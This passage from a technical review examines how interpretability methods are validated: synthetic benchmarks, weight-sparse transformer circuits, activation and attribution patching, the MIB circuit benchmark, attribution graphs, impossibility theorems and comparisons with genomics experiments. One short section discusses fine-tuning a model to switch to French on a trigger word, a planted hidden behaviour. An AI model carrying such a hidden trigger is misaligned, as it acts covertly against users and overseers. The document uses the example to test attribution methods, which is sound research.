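In Yang and Kim's benchmark, *BAM*, one object or scene decides the label. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) added rules that combine objects. Its benchmark, SMERF, uses black 64 × 64-pixel images that can contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, giving 12 possible combinations. One rule assigns the label 1 only if both boxes are present. After training, the researchers measured the network's accuracy on new images of each combination separately. If accuracy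 is nearly perfect on all 12, the letter cannot be affecting the network's answers.

A map counted as successful if more than half of its total attribution fell on the objects that decide the label. When a single object decided the label, most methods succeeded on average, except the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and a related method. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule was the only method to succeed on every combination that included both relevant and irrelevant objects. Scores fell as more objects appeared in the image, even when the extra objects had no effect on the label.

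For rules that combine objects, only one version of layer-wise relevance propagation succeeded on every combination, and it did so for only one rule. Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object whatever the rule, so a user could not have worked out the rule from its maps. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst results fell far below the threshold, even for the simple rules.

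The threshold is demanding. The large box covers 100 of the 4,096 pixels and the small one covers 16, so a random map would put about 2.4 per cent of its attribution on the large box and 0.4 per cent on the small one. A map that puts 30 per cent on the large box fails, even though that is 12 times the chance level.

Some of the answers SMERF treats as correct are also problematic. Under one of the combined rules, an image with the large box but not the small one gets the label 0, and an image without the large box gets 0 if the letter is A. For an image with an A and only the large box, Kim and colleagues require the map to highlight the box and avoid the letter. But removing either one leaves the label at 0, since each is enough alone. The accuracy check confirms which label the network gives to each combination, but not whether the network relies on the letter or the box. SMERF's results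 are most reliable for the simple rules, which have no such redundancy.

#### Language models with one known behaviour

Fine-tuning a language model to show one chosen behaviour leaves similar gaps. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer in French whenever the prompt contains the word "harbour". The developer can confirm that the word triggers the behaviour by comparing prompts with and without it, and an attribution map for the switch to French should then highlight the word. The developer would also have to test "port" and "dock", since the model may have learned a broader trigger than intended. The default rules in the fine-tuned models of Ye and colleagues show how easily a model can learn a rule other than the intended one.

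Such tests can establish which words matter but not which internal parts carry out the behaviour. Establishing the latter would require training that also constrains those parts, as *InterpBench* does for far smaller models.

### Networks trained to be simple enough to read

A newer approach makes whatever mechanism the network learns easier to find, without prescribing one. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest set of parts that could perform the task while all other parts were held at their average activation. The resulting circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in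 ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer computes two signals at the opening mark. One indicates that a quotation mark is present, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An attribution map can be checked against it, and should credit the opening mark and not the text inside the string.

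This circuit, unlike those in *InterpBench*, is a finding about a trained network, so it could be wrong. Across the tasks, disabling everything outside a circuit preserved performance, and disabling the circuit severely damaged it. But parts were disabled by replacing their activations with averages, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge is an imperfect test. Scoring attribution methods against these circuits would probably favor methods that work by similar replacements.

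A second circuit passed a more independent test. The model determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce or fully explain a frontier model.

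### Whether results carry over to ordinary networks

These networks may be too small and simple to show whether a method would work on a language model. An *InterpBench* model performs one task, while a language model performs thousands with the same weights. A method could succeed on an *InterpBench* model because the model computes so little else. The researchers largely accept this limitation. Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled models "a minimum bar", and Gupta and colleagues left out sparse autoencoders because their models have too few features for a proper test.

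Researchers who use these networks as tests argue that a method's failure on them is still informative. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find a circuit in a tiny transformer with one task won't give faithful results in a leading language model. Yang and Kim say, more cautiously, that a method that fails an easy test is likely to fail harder ones.

Other benchmarks support the first half of this position better than the second. GradCAM did very well on pasted objects but badly on realistic synthetic DNA, so passing an easy test guarantees little. But the plain gradient, which failed on SMERF's simplest rules, had the best combined score on human genotypes, and its length almost always identified the planted words in BERT. A built network can be hard for a method in ways that ordinary networks are not. The tiny gradients in *InterpBench* may be one example, and Lindner and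 colleagues note that some methods might depend on properties that only real models have.

A failure is more informative when researchers find its cause and then look for the same cause in ordinary networks. They have done this for the choice of reference in integrated gradients, which affected results in the hand-built colour counter, BERT and networks trained on DNA. Gao and colleagues did something similar with the bracket circuit. They gave the same long lists to ordinary models of similar ability, which made the same mistake.

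## Interventions inside language models whose mechanism is unknown

Nobody designs an ordinary language model to follow a particular circuit, so researchers have no known mechanism to compare an explanation with. They can still change any part of the network while it runs and measure how the output changes, much as biologists silence an enhancer and measure the gene's expression.

### Swapping an activation between two prompts

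Activation patching is the kind of intervention that the *InterpBench* training relied on. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". To find the parts of a model that supply the city, one proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Choose one part of the model, such as the output of one MLP layer.
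3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite that part's activation with the saved one.
4. Let the later layers run as usual, and compare the scores for "Rome" and "Paris".
5. Repeat for every part of interest.

A common measure $m$ is the difference between the two logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Suppose $m$, the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris", is 4 on the Colosseum prompt and −4 on the Louvre prompt. If patching one part of the model lowers $m$ from 4 to 1, that part alone can shift the answer by 3 of the 8 units between the prompts. If $m$ stays at 4, either the part does not carry the information that distinguishes the landmarks or another part carries it too.

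Both prompts are English statements about a location, so patching between them doesn't identify the parts that only handle English or locations. Swapping in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead identify the parts that represent the language. Ablation is less selective because it overwrites an activation with zeros, or with its average over many texts, which removes everything the part was doing.

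One can also patch in the opposite direction, by restoring one part of a run that gives the wrong answer. The two directions find different things when two parts work together:

| | Disrupt one part of a correct run | Restore one part of an incorrect run |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts are needed | Output changes | No effect |
| Either part is enough | No effect | Correct output returns |

Restoring parts therefore reveals the redundancy that single deletions miss, but it can overstate the importance of late layers. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer, because its saved activation already includes the head's effect. Restoring the head alone does not, although the head is just as necessary.

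### A patch tests the network, CRISPRi tests the cell

CRISPRi and ablation both silence a part in its natural place, and the measured effect includes the reactions of everything else. Patching is more selective and resembles replacing one enhancer with another. Interventions in a network have no measurement noise, and they do not spread to neighbouring parts the way CRISPRi's KRAB repressor does.

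A CRISPRi experiment can show that a DNA model is wrong, because the model predicts what happens in a cell and the experiment measures the cell. Patching a language model measures the same network that the explanation describes, so it can show that the explanation is unfaithful, but not whether the network's outputs are correct about anything outside it. The closest genomic equivalent is shuffling an enhancer in Enformer's input, which measures Enformer's response and not the cell's.

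Patching provides ground truth about how the model responds to a particular change. There is no counterpart to biological validity, because although an atlas can confirm that the Colosseum is in Rome, nothing outside the model determines which layer should retrieve that fact.

### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Each patch requires another run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates the effects of all these patches from two forward runs and one backward run. If $a$ is an activation in the run under study and $a_{\text{other}}$ is its value on the other prompt, the estimate is

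$$\widehat{\Delta} = (a_{\text{other}} - a) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

This resembles gradient-times-input, with the other prompt as the reference, and it can fail in the same way where the output is flat.

Kramár and colleagues found that saturated attention often causes such failures. An attention head divides its weight among the earlier positions. If only one position's raw score $z$ changes, its weight follows the curve $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, up to a shift in $z$, which is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose the output measure equals this weight, and $z$ is 6 on the original prompt and −2 on the other. A real patch lowers the weight from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. Attribution patching instead multiplies the change in $z$ by the slope at 6, which is only about 0.0025, and gives $-8 \times 0.0025 = -0.02$, an estimate about 44 times too small.

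The estimate for the reverse patch, from −2 to 6, happens to be accurate. The slope at −2 is 0.105, so the estimated change is 0.84, close to the real change of 0.88. The method can therefore work for a patch in one direction and fail for its reverse.

Researchers have tried two kinds of repair. Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights after the patch and use the gradient only for the later steps. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a term for the curvature of the output. With $\delta = a_{\text{other}} - a$ and $H$ as the matrix of second derivatives, their estimate is

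$$\widehat{\Delta}_{2} = \delta \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a} + \frac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta$$

They can also divide the change into several steps and apply the formula to each. The table gives the results for the saturated head.

| Method | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Real patch | −0.88 |
| Attribution patching | −0.02 |
| With curvature, one step | −0.10 |
| With curvature, five steps | −0.92 |
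| Recomputed attention weights | −0.88 |

Gradient estimates can also fail when effects nearly cancel. Suppose a part of the model raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, ten times too small. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

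### How closely the estimates match real patches

The published comparisons vary widely. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared estimated and real effects in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates were about twice as large as the real effects and explained only 27 per cent of their variance. Yet they recovered known circuits better than ACDC, which uses real patches, on two of three tasks. This is possible because good recovery only requires the right connections to rank near the top. The known circuits were also an uncertain standard, because other researchers had worked them out by hand.

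*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) used the two-person language task included in *InterpBench*. For the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large, the estimates from attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the effects of real patches. The paper's own method reached 0.956 with about the same amount of computation. It uses the same formula as attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which treats attention weights and normalisation factors as constants. The gains were smaller for the outputs of attention layers. This kind of correlation depends heavily on the largest values, so a few badly estimated activations could account for much of the difference.

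Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five components with the largest real effects, as a share of the range of real effects. The error ranged from 7 to 69 per cent across 14 pairs of models and tasks. In GPT-2, one attention head that detects repeated words ranked seventh by real effect but 27th by attribution patching, and adding the curvature term raised it to 12th. On the two-person task in Llama-3.1-8B, five steps with the curvature term lowered the error from 19.8 to 3.5 per cent.

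Effects on factual recall were harder to estimate. In the model Pythia-410M, five steps lowered the error only from 68.7 to 64.4 per cent, and integrated gradients with ten steps reached 63.9 per cent. Integrating the gradient along the path of a single activation must converge to the real effect, so if both methods level off near 64 per cent, curvature is probably not the main cause of the remaining error. The real and estimated effects may not correspond to exactly the same change.

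Another approach is to measure a few effects exactly and use them to correct the attribution estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error in one GPT-2 example, and that each component's error tended to recur from prompt to prompt. On factual completion, corrections learned from separate prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79 per cent. They caution that accurate effects for single components do not guarantee a faithful circuit, because testing a circuit means changing many components at once.

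Sometimes the estimates are not good enough to find a circuit. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of errors with balanced brackets, found no reasonably faithful circuits with edge attribution patching (EAP), so it returned to real patches. A compromise that takes less computation is to use the estimates as a filter and verify the highest-ranked parts with real patches. Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of the low-ranked parts, which puts a statistical limit on how large an effect the filter could have missed.

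### A common benchmark for circuits

*MIB* compares methods on four kinds of task: the two-person sentences, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. For each example, the benchmark specifies a second prompt that supplies the replacement activations.

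To score a circuit $C$, one replaces everything outside it and measures how much of the full model $N$'s logit difference $m$ survives. With $\varnothing$ as the model with everything replaced,

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A method supplies circuits $C_k$ that contain different shares $k$ of the model's connections, from 0.1 per cent upwards. The benchmark then calculates two areas:

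$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\, dk$$

CPR should be high and CMD should be low. The table shows some of the CMD scores.

| Method | Two-person task, GPT-2 | Two-person task, Qwen | Arithmetic, Llama | Harder science, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Real patches, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | | |
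| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP, average activations as replacement | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| EAP with integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.76 |

EAP with integrated gradients over the inputs did best on average across both measures. Actual patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, where estimates of its effects did much better. One possible reason is that patching is slow, so the researchers ran it on fewer examples. Another is that patching connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing thousands together, though EAP has the same limitation.

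A method can get a low CMD score even if its small circuits fail, because the area is measured on a linear scale of $k$ and small circuits hardly affect it. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at up to 2 per cent of the connections, and everything from 5 per cent on, would still score about 0.035. The random score of 0.75 is consistent with this, since a method would get the same score if its circuits recovered nothing until half the connections were in place. CPR has a different drawback as a test of faithfulness, which is that scores can go well above 1, the value for a perfect match. On the two-person task in Gemma, the leading method scored 3.20, presumably because its circuits leave out parts of the model that suppress the right answer.

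The benchmark also favours methods that replace activations the same way it does. The researchers expected this, since a circuit found with activations from the second prompt is tested with activations from that same prompt. Deletion tests give masking methods a similar advantage.

A second part of *MIB* tests whether an activation represents a particular step in a proposed algorithm. For example, a model adding 17 and 25 may store a signal for the carried one. Researchers replace the candidate signal with its value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, and check whether the answer changes from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search, which trains a projection of the activation to behave like the proposed variable, did best overall, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. No method convincingly found the carry signal, but the models may not use one,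 so this failure may be evidence against the proposed algorithm rather than the methods.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the first open competition on the benchmark. Three teams entered the circuit track. Averaging the scores of several methods helped, as did discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples, but no method scored best on both measures. In the other track, nonlinear projections greatly improved results on some tasks. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible projection may learn the variable itself, so the intervention could succeed even if the model never used that variable.

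### Checking attribution graphs by intervention

Anthropic's attribution graphs describe a whole chain of steps for one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to express the layers' outputs through a small number of active features. In a test on an 18-layer model, the model with the transcoder chose the same next token as the original for 50 per cent of the prompts. The test left out the easiest cases, using only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence.

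To build the graph, they add the substitute's errors on the prompt back in and hold the attention patterns fixed. The corrected substitute reproduces the model's output exactly, but adding the errors guarantees this, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. They then remove the least influential nodes, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by 20 per cent.

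In one example, the model completes the invented acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contains paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters to the answer. "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the model's attention patterns, which the method does not explain.

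To check a graph, the researchers change a feature in the original model and see whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. This tests the graph's faithfulness, because the original model can respond differently from its substitute. They describe the results as "generally qualitatively consistent", with some deviations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. That share reflects the researchers' judgement of what they could understand, not how often interventions succeeded.

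Anthropic released the method for open-weight models with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). The accompanying library, *circuit-tracer*, lets users set features to chosen values and observe the output. A later project, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, groups features by how they respond to varied prompts. For two prompts about capital cities, its simplified graphs averaged 0.53 on a replacement score and 0.83 on a completeness score. Both scores measure how much of a graph runs through features instead of unexplained errors, so a high value does not show that the model would respond to a change as the graph predicts. The project also swapped entities in the prompts to test whether an explanation carries over to the altered prompts. The results suggested that features in early and late layers generalise differently.

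### Other parts can compensate

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer partly compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might teach a network to cope with missing parts. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that work at about 70% of the original effect. At that rate, ablating a component that normally adds 3 units to the right answer's logit would lower the logit by only 0.9.

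Redundant enhancers cause the same kind of underestimate in CRISPRi experiments. In a network, however, researchers can hold the later layers at their original values while they ablate a component, which prevents compensation and isolates the component's direct effect. Nobody can hold the rest of a cell constant like this. Both figures are correct. The model loses 0.9 when the component is removed, while the component contributes 3 when the model is intact.

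### Patched states that never occur naturally

Like a masked input, an intervention can put a network into a state that no ordinary text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) demonstrates such shifts for three common techniques, including sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search. The altered activations differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differ from each other. Yet earlier work had found that such interventions often change behaviour as intended. An intervention can therefore produce the expected output without showing how the model normally produces it.

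*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, notes that replacing activations with zeros or averages is especially open to this objection. Researchers usually respond by taking the replacements from another real prompt, so that each value is one the network actually produces. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends swapping tokens over other ways of corrupting a prompt. Each activation is then natural, but the combination may not be, because no text produces a single Louvre activation in a network that is otherwise processing a prompt about the Colosseum.

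Swapping activations position by position also requires prompts with the same number of tokens. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from damaged inputs, therefore patched prompts with replaced or misspelled words only when the token count stayed the same, and left out prompts with missing or extra words.

### Results depend on the replacement

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices behind any ablation test of a circuit:

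- how finely to divide the network
- whether to replace components or the connections between them
- what value to put in their place
- at which token positions
- whether to disrupt a correct run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

The published studies it compares all differ in at least one of these choices, so their faithfulness scores are not directly comparable. A single choice can change a score substantially. In *MIB*, switching the replacement values from the second prompt's activations to averages raised EAP's CMD on GPT-2 from 0.03 to 0.29.

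Fixing the second prompt for every example, as *MIB* does, makes the comparison between methods fair, but it doesn't make that choice of prompt the only correct one. The results should depend partly on the second prompt, because changing it changes what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds the parts of the model that distinguish the two leaders. It misses the parts that register that the answer should be a country, because both answers are countries. Finding those parts requires a second prompt with a different kind of answer.

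## What validation in genomics implies for other networks

Suppose an attribution method recovers known biology in DNA models. It would be convenient if people could then trust the same method on a language model, where there is no cell to check against. That inference requires four things to be true:

1. The method found the biology by reading the network, rather than by luck or from the input alone.
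2. The network relies on that biology.
3. Whatever made the method work on the DNA network also holds for the language model.
4. People want to know the same thing about the language model that the method revealed about the DNA model.

Researchers can correct for chance, and they can randomise the network's weights to see whether the attribution map depends on them. The other conditions are harder to establish.

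### Biology that the network may not use

A method can find a lot of familiar biology in a network that has learned little about how genes control one another. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examines Geneformer and scGPT, two models that learn from gene activity in individual cells rather than from DNA. Kendiukhov used sparse autoencoders to split the models' activations into features, switched off one feature at a time, and recorded how features in later layers responded. By the paper's measure, about 53 per cent of the connections it found made biological sense. But the predicted directions of change matched CRISPRi experiments only 56.4 per cent of the time, when guessing would get about 50 per cent if increases and decreases were equally common. Kendiukhov concludes that the models encode which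 genes are active together rather than how genes control one another.

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports a similar gap in the same two models. Between 45 and 59 per cent of the features matched known biology, but the figure for regulatory specificity was only 6.2 per cent.

If the researchers had tested sparse autoencoders only against annotations, the method would have looked very successful. It did poorly against the CRISPRi data, but those data don't show why. The models may never have learned gene regulation, or they may store it in a form that the autoencoders miss. A poor result in biology is therefore weak evidence about how the method would do on a language model.

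### Why the method's axioms are no guarantee

None of this would matter if a method were guaranteed to work on every network. Zhou and colleagues argue that the mathematical axioms behind integrated gradients and Shapley values don't provide this guarantee, although they are often thought to. The axioms concern properties such as what the scores add up to, not whether the scores identify meaningful biology.

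They cite *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), which proved a more damaging result about every method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction for the reference. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function.

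Imagine a user who sees one input's score and has to decide whether raising that input slightly would raise or lower the prediction. Specificity is the user's lowest chance of being right among all the networks where the prediction rises, and sensitivity is the lowest chance among all those where it falls. The theorem states that

$$\text{Specificity} \leq 1 - \text{Sensitivity}$$

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both. In the worst case, then, the score is no help at all.

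A model with a single input shows why. If the input is $x = 1$ and the reference is 0, every method that satisfies completeness gives the input the score $f(1) - f(0)$.

| Model | Score | Slope at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $f(x) = x$ | 1 | 1 |
| $f(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ | 1 | −1 |
| $f(x) = x$ from 0.5 upwards, $3x - 1$ below | 2 | 1 |

The first two models have the same score but respond in opposite ways to a small increase. The first and third behave identically near the input but have different scores because they differ near the reference.

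#### What the theorem requires

The proof assumes that the input can vary continuously around its actual value and that the reference includes values outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the networks can behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. The result concerns the worst case among these networks, so training may still usually produce better-behaved ones.

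Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. For models of the form $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, they state that the score has the wrong sign between 25 and 50 per cent of the time at $x = 1$. The error rate depends on the reference more than their stated condition suggests. With $n = 2$, the sign is wrong 31 per cent of the time if the reference is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability, but only about 2 per cent of the time if the reference is always 0.8, which also meets the condition. A reference close to the input makes the score behave much more like a slope.

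They also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image collections. Shapley values and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test of whether a small change to one input would raise the prediction or strongly affect it. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The image test was hard because it changed one pixel at a time, and a single pixel rarely affects the prediction much. Finding a motif is easier because researchers can add the scores of ten or more neighbouring bases.

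So the theorem does not contradict the success of integrated gradients on CTCF. That success was specific to particular trained networks and to the task of locating a motif. It does not show that, in a language model, strengthening an input with a positive score would raise the output, or that an input with a score of zero has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that drew the second conclusion, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patient survival.

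#### Four letters and a large vocabulary

Bilodeau and colleagues expect their proof to extend to discrete inputs that take "more than a few distinct values". It is unclear whether four letters are enough, but the same ambiguity can arise with DNA. Suppose a position has a C and the reference is an equal mixture of the four bases. Two networks make these predictions:

| Base at this position | Network 1 | Network 2 |
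|---|---|---|
| C (actual) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| G | 0.5 | 0 |
| T | 0.5 | 0 |

The average is 0.625 for both networks, so any complete method gives the C a score of 0.375 in each. But changing the C to an A lowers the first network's prediction by 0.5 and raises the second's by 0.5.

With DNA, this problem is easy to avoid by running the network on all three alternative bases, as ISM does. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model until the answer is clear. But the number of queries can grow quickly. In their example, detecting whether a network is sensitive to small changes in ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 evaluations for a success rate above 90 per cent.

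DNA has only four letters, so a complete ISM map of a 512-base window takes 1,536 predictions for the mutated sequences. ISM's good record in genomics is partly due to being able to test every single-base substitution. A 512-token prompt with a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 51 million single-token substitutions. Most would produce nonsense, so a researcher would test only a selection, and the result would depend on how they chose it.

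### Several explanations for one network

A further problem is that more than one explanation of a network's internal steps may pass the available tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logical functions and searched for every explanation that met the usual standards. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a".

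The researchers first looked for circuits that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then asked which logical operation each neuron in a circuit performed, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

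The same activations can have several interpretations, depending on which values count as "true". Suppose a neuron's activation is $a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1. The neuron computes "a or b" if the threshold for "true" is 0.5, and "a and b" if it is 1.5. Many of the 535.8 interpretations may therefore be different labels for the same numbers, which is less alarming than hundreds of rival mechanisms. The 85 circuits are harder to dismiss because they consist of different parts.

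As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. Language models are much larger and trained on far more tasks, so the first trend would suggest they have more interpretations and the second that they have fewer. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to such models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale has to show why.

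If two circuits in a DNA model make the same predictions, a laboratory experiment would not settle which is right, because both would match the results equally well. This ambiguity matters less for attribution maps, because a map such as ISM is fully determined once the researcher has fixed the network, the input and the changes to make to that input.

Retraining a network can still change its attribution maps. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. Complete here means that the ranking orders every pair of inputs, not that scores add up to a total. The computer-checked proof relies on the fact that equally good models can use correlated inputs differently.

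Suppose the GATA1 and TAL1 motifs always occur together, and half of all training runs produce a network that relies on GATA1 while the other half produce one that relies on TAL1. Unless a method leaves the two motifs unranked, its ranking must change from run to run to be faithful to each network, because a fixed ranking would be wrong about half of them. A method validated on one network may thus give a different answer on the next, with the same data and architecture, and be right both times. If a map can change this much between two runs on the same DNA, a good score on one DNA network is weak evidence of what a map of a language model will look like.

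### Plausible findings about a known machine

Neuroscientists, like people who interpret language models, do not know what a correct account of the system they study would be. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the 3,510-transistor processor of the Apple I, and treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours.

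| Method | Finding | What the chip really does |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped every game, and the remaining 385 stopped only one or two | Transistors carry out simple functions such as addition, and none is specific to a game |
| Relate each transistor's activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors responded strongly to brightness | The five examples shown have no direct role in brightness |
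| Test whether activity in one region predicts later activity in another | Registers influence the accumulator, but in Pitfall the accumulator does not influence the registers | The influence runs both ways |
| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Some patterns matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real but explain little about how the chip processes information |

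The experiment correctly measured the effects of removing transistors, but it would be a mistake to infer from them that the chip contains a "Donkey Kong transistor". It would be the same mistake to disable an attention head, see the model fail to answer "Rome" and call that head the "Rome head".

Jonas and Kording think that removing parts of the chip would have been more informative if they had isolated a single function, for instance by making the chip repeat one calculation. Activation patching between closely matched prompts is meant to isolate a function in this way, so it is a better method than the one that failed on the chip. The chip study is also less precise than the benchmarks for neural networks, because it has no numerical score for understanding and Jonas and Kording judged the results against a textbook account of the processor.

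"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" warns against generalising from processors to brains, but says that a method that can't make sense of a simple processor is unlikely to make sense of a brain. More generally, a finding can be statistically solid and look familiar to experts yet be a poor guide to how the system works.

This is a particular danger for interpretability. In other AI research, a bad training method leads to a low score on a public benchmark, and people drop it. No outside benchmark will reliably detect a mistaken explanation of a network, so researchers have to design their own tests for ways they could be fooling themselves.

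Networks with known mechanisms fill only part of this gap, because they may differ too much from ordinary networks. Reporter assays come closest to an outside benchmark because they revealed the weakness of plain gradients. They could reveal it only because ISM did better on the same network.

### Short motifs and scattered meaning

An attribution method chosen for its success on DNA may not work well on text. Many of the genomic tests give high scores to attributions that peak sharply over a short stretch of neighbouring bases, whereas the tone of a review or the argument of an essay can depend on hundreds of words.

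Suppose the ten bases of a motif each contribute 0.1 to a DNA model's prediction, and 200 words each contribute 0.005 to a text model's, so the total is 1 in both cases. If an attribution method's scores have a typical error of 0.02 per position, each base's contribution is five times the error, while each word's is only a quarter of it. The method would clearly show which bases matter, but its scores for individual words would be almost useless. Adding up the scores over whole sentences would help, but someone would first have to decide which words belong together.

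The output that a map explains is also less clearly defined for text. AlphaGenome has thousands of outputs, but an assay defines each of them, so "the predicted accessibility in liver cells" has one meaning. A chatbot produces a probability for every possible next token, and repeats this for each token it writes. If it answers a question about chest pain with "Please see a doctor", a map for the first token mostly explains why the answer begins with "Please", though the same advice could have begun with "You should". To explain the advice, a researcher has to define a quantity that covers all the ways of giving it, and two reasonable definitions may lead to different maps.

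These differences matter less when a method fails because of a component that both kinds of network share. For example, testing a method on a DNA model with attention layers could show that the method's gradients vanish when attention saturates.

### Three views on what to carry over

#### Scientific models as proving grounds

On one view, researchers should develop interpretability methods on systems whose workings are known before applying them to systems that nobody understands. Jonas and Kording propose the microprocessor as such a known system. *InterPLM* (2024) takes a milder position in biology. It used sparse autoencoders to find features in ESM-2, a language model of protein sequences, and compared those features with a database of known protein properties, such as the sites where a protein carries out its chemical reaction. It presented these comparisons as "new evaluation metrics"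 for the autoencoders.

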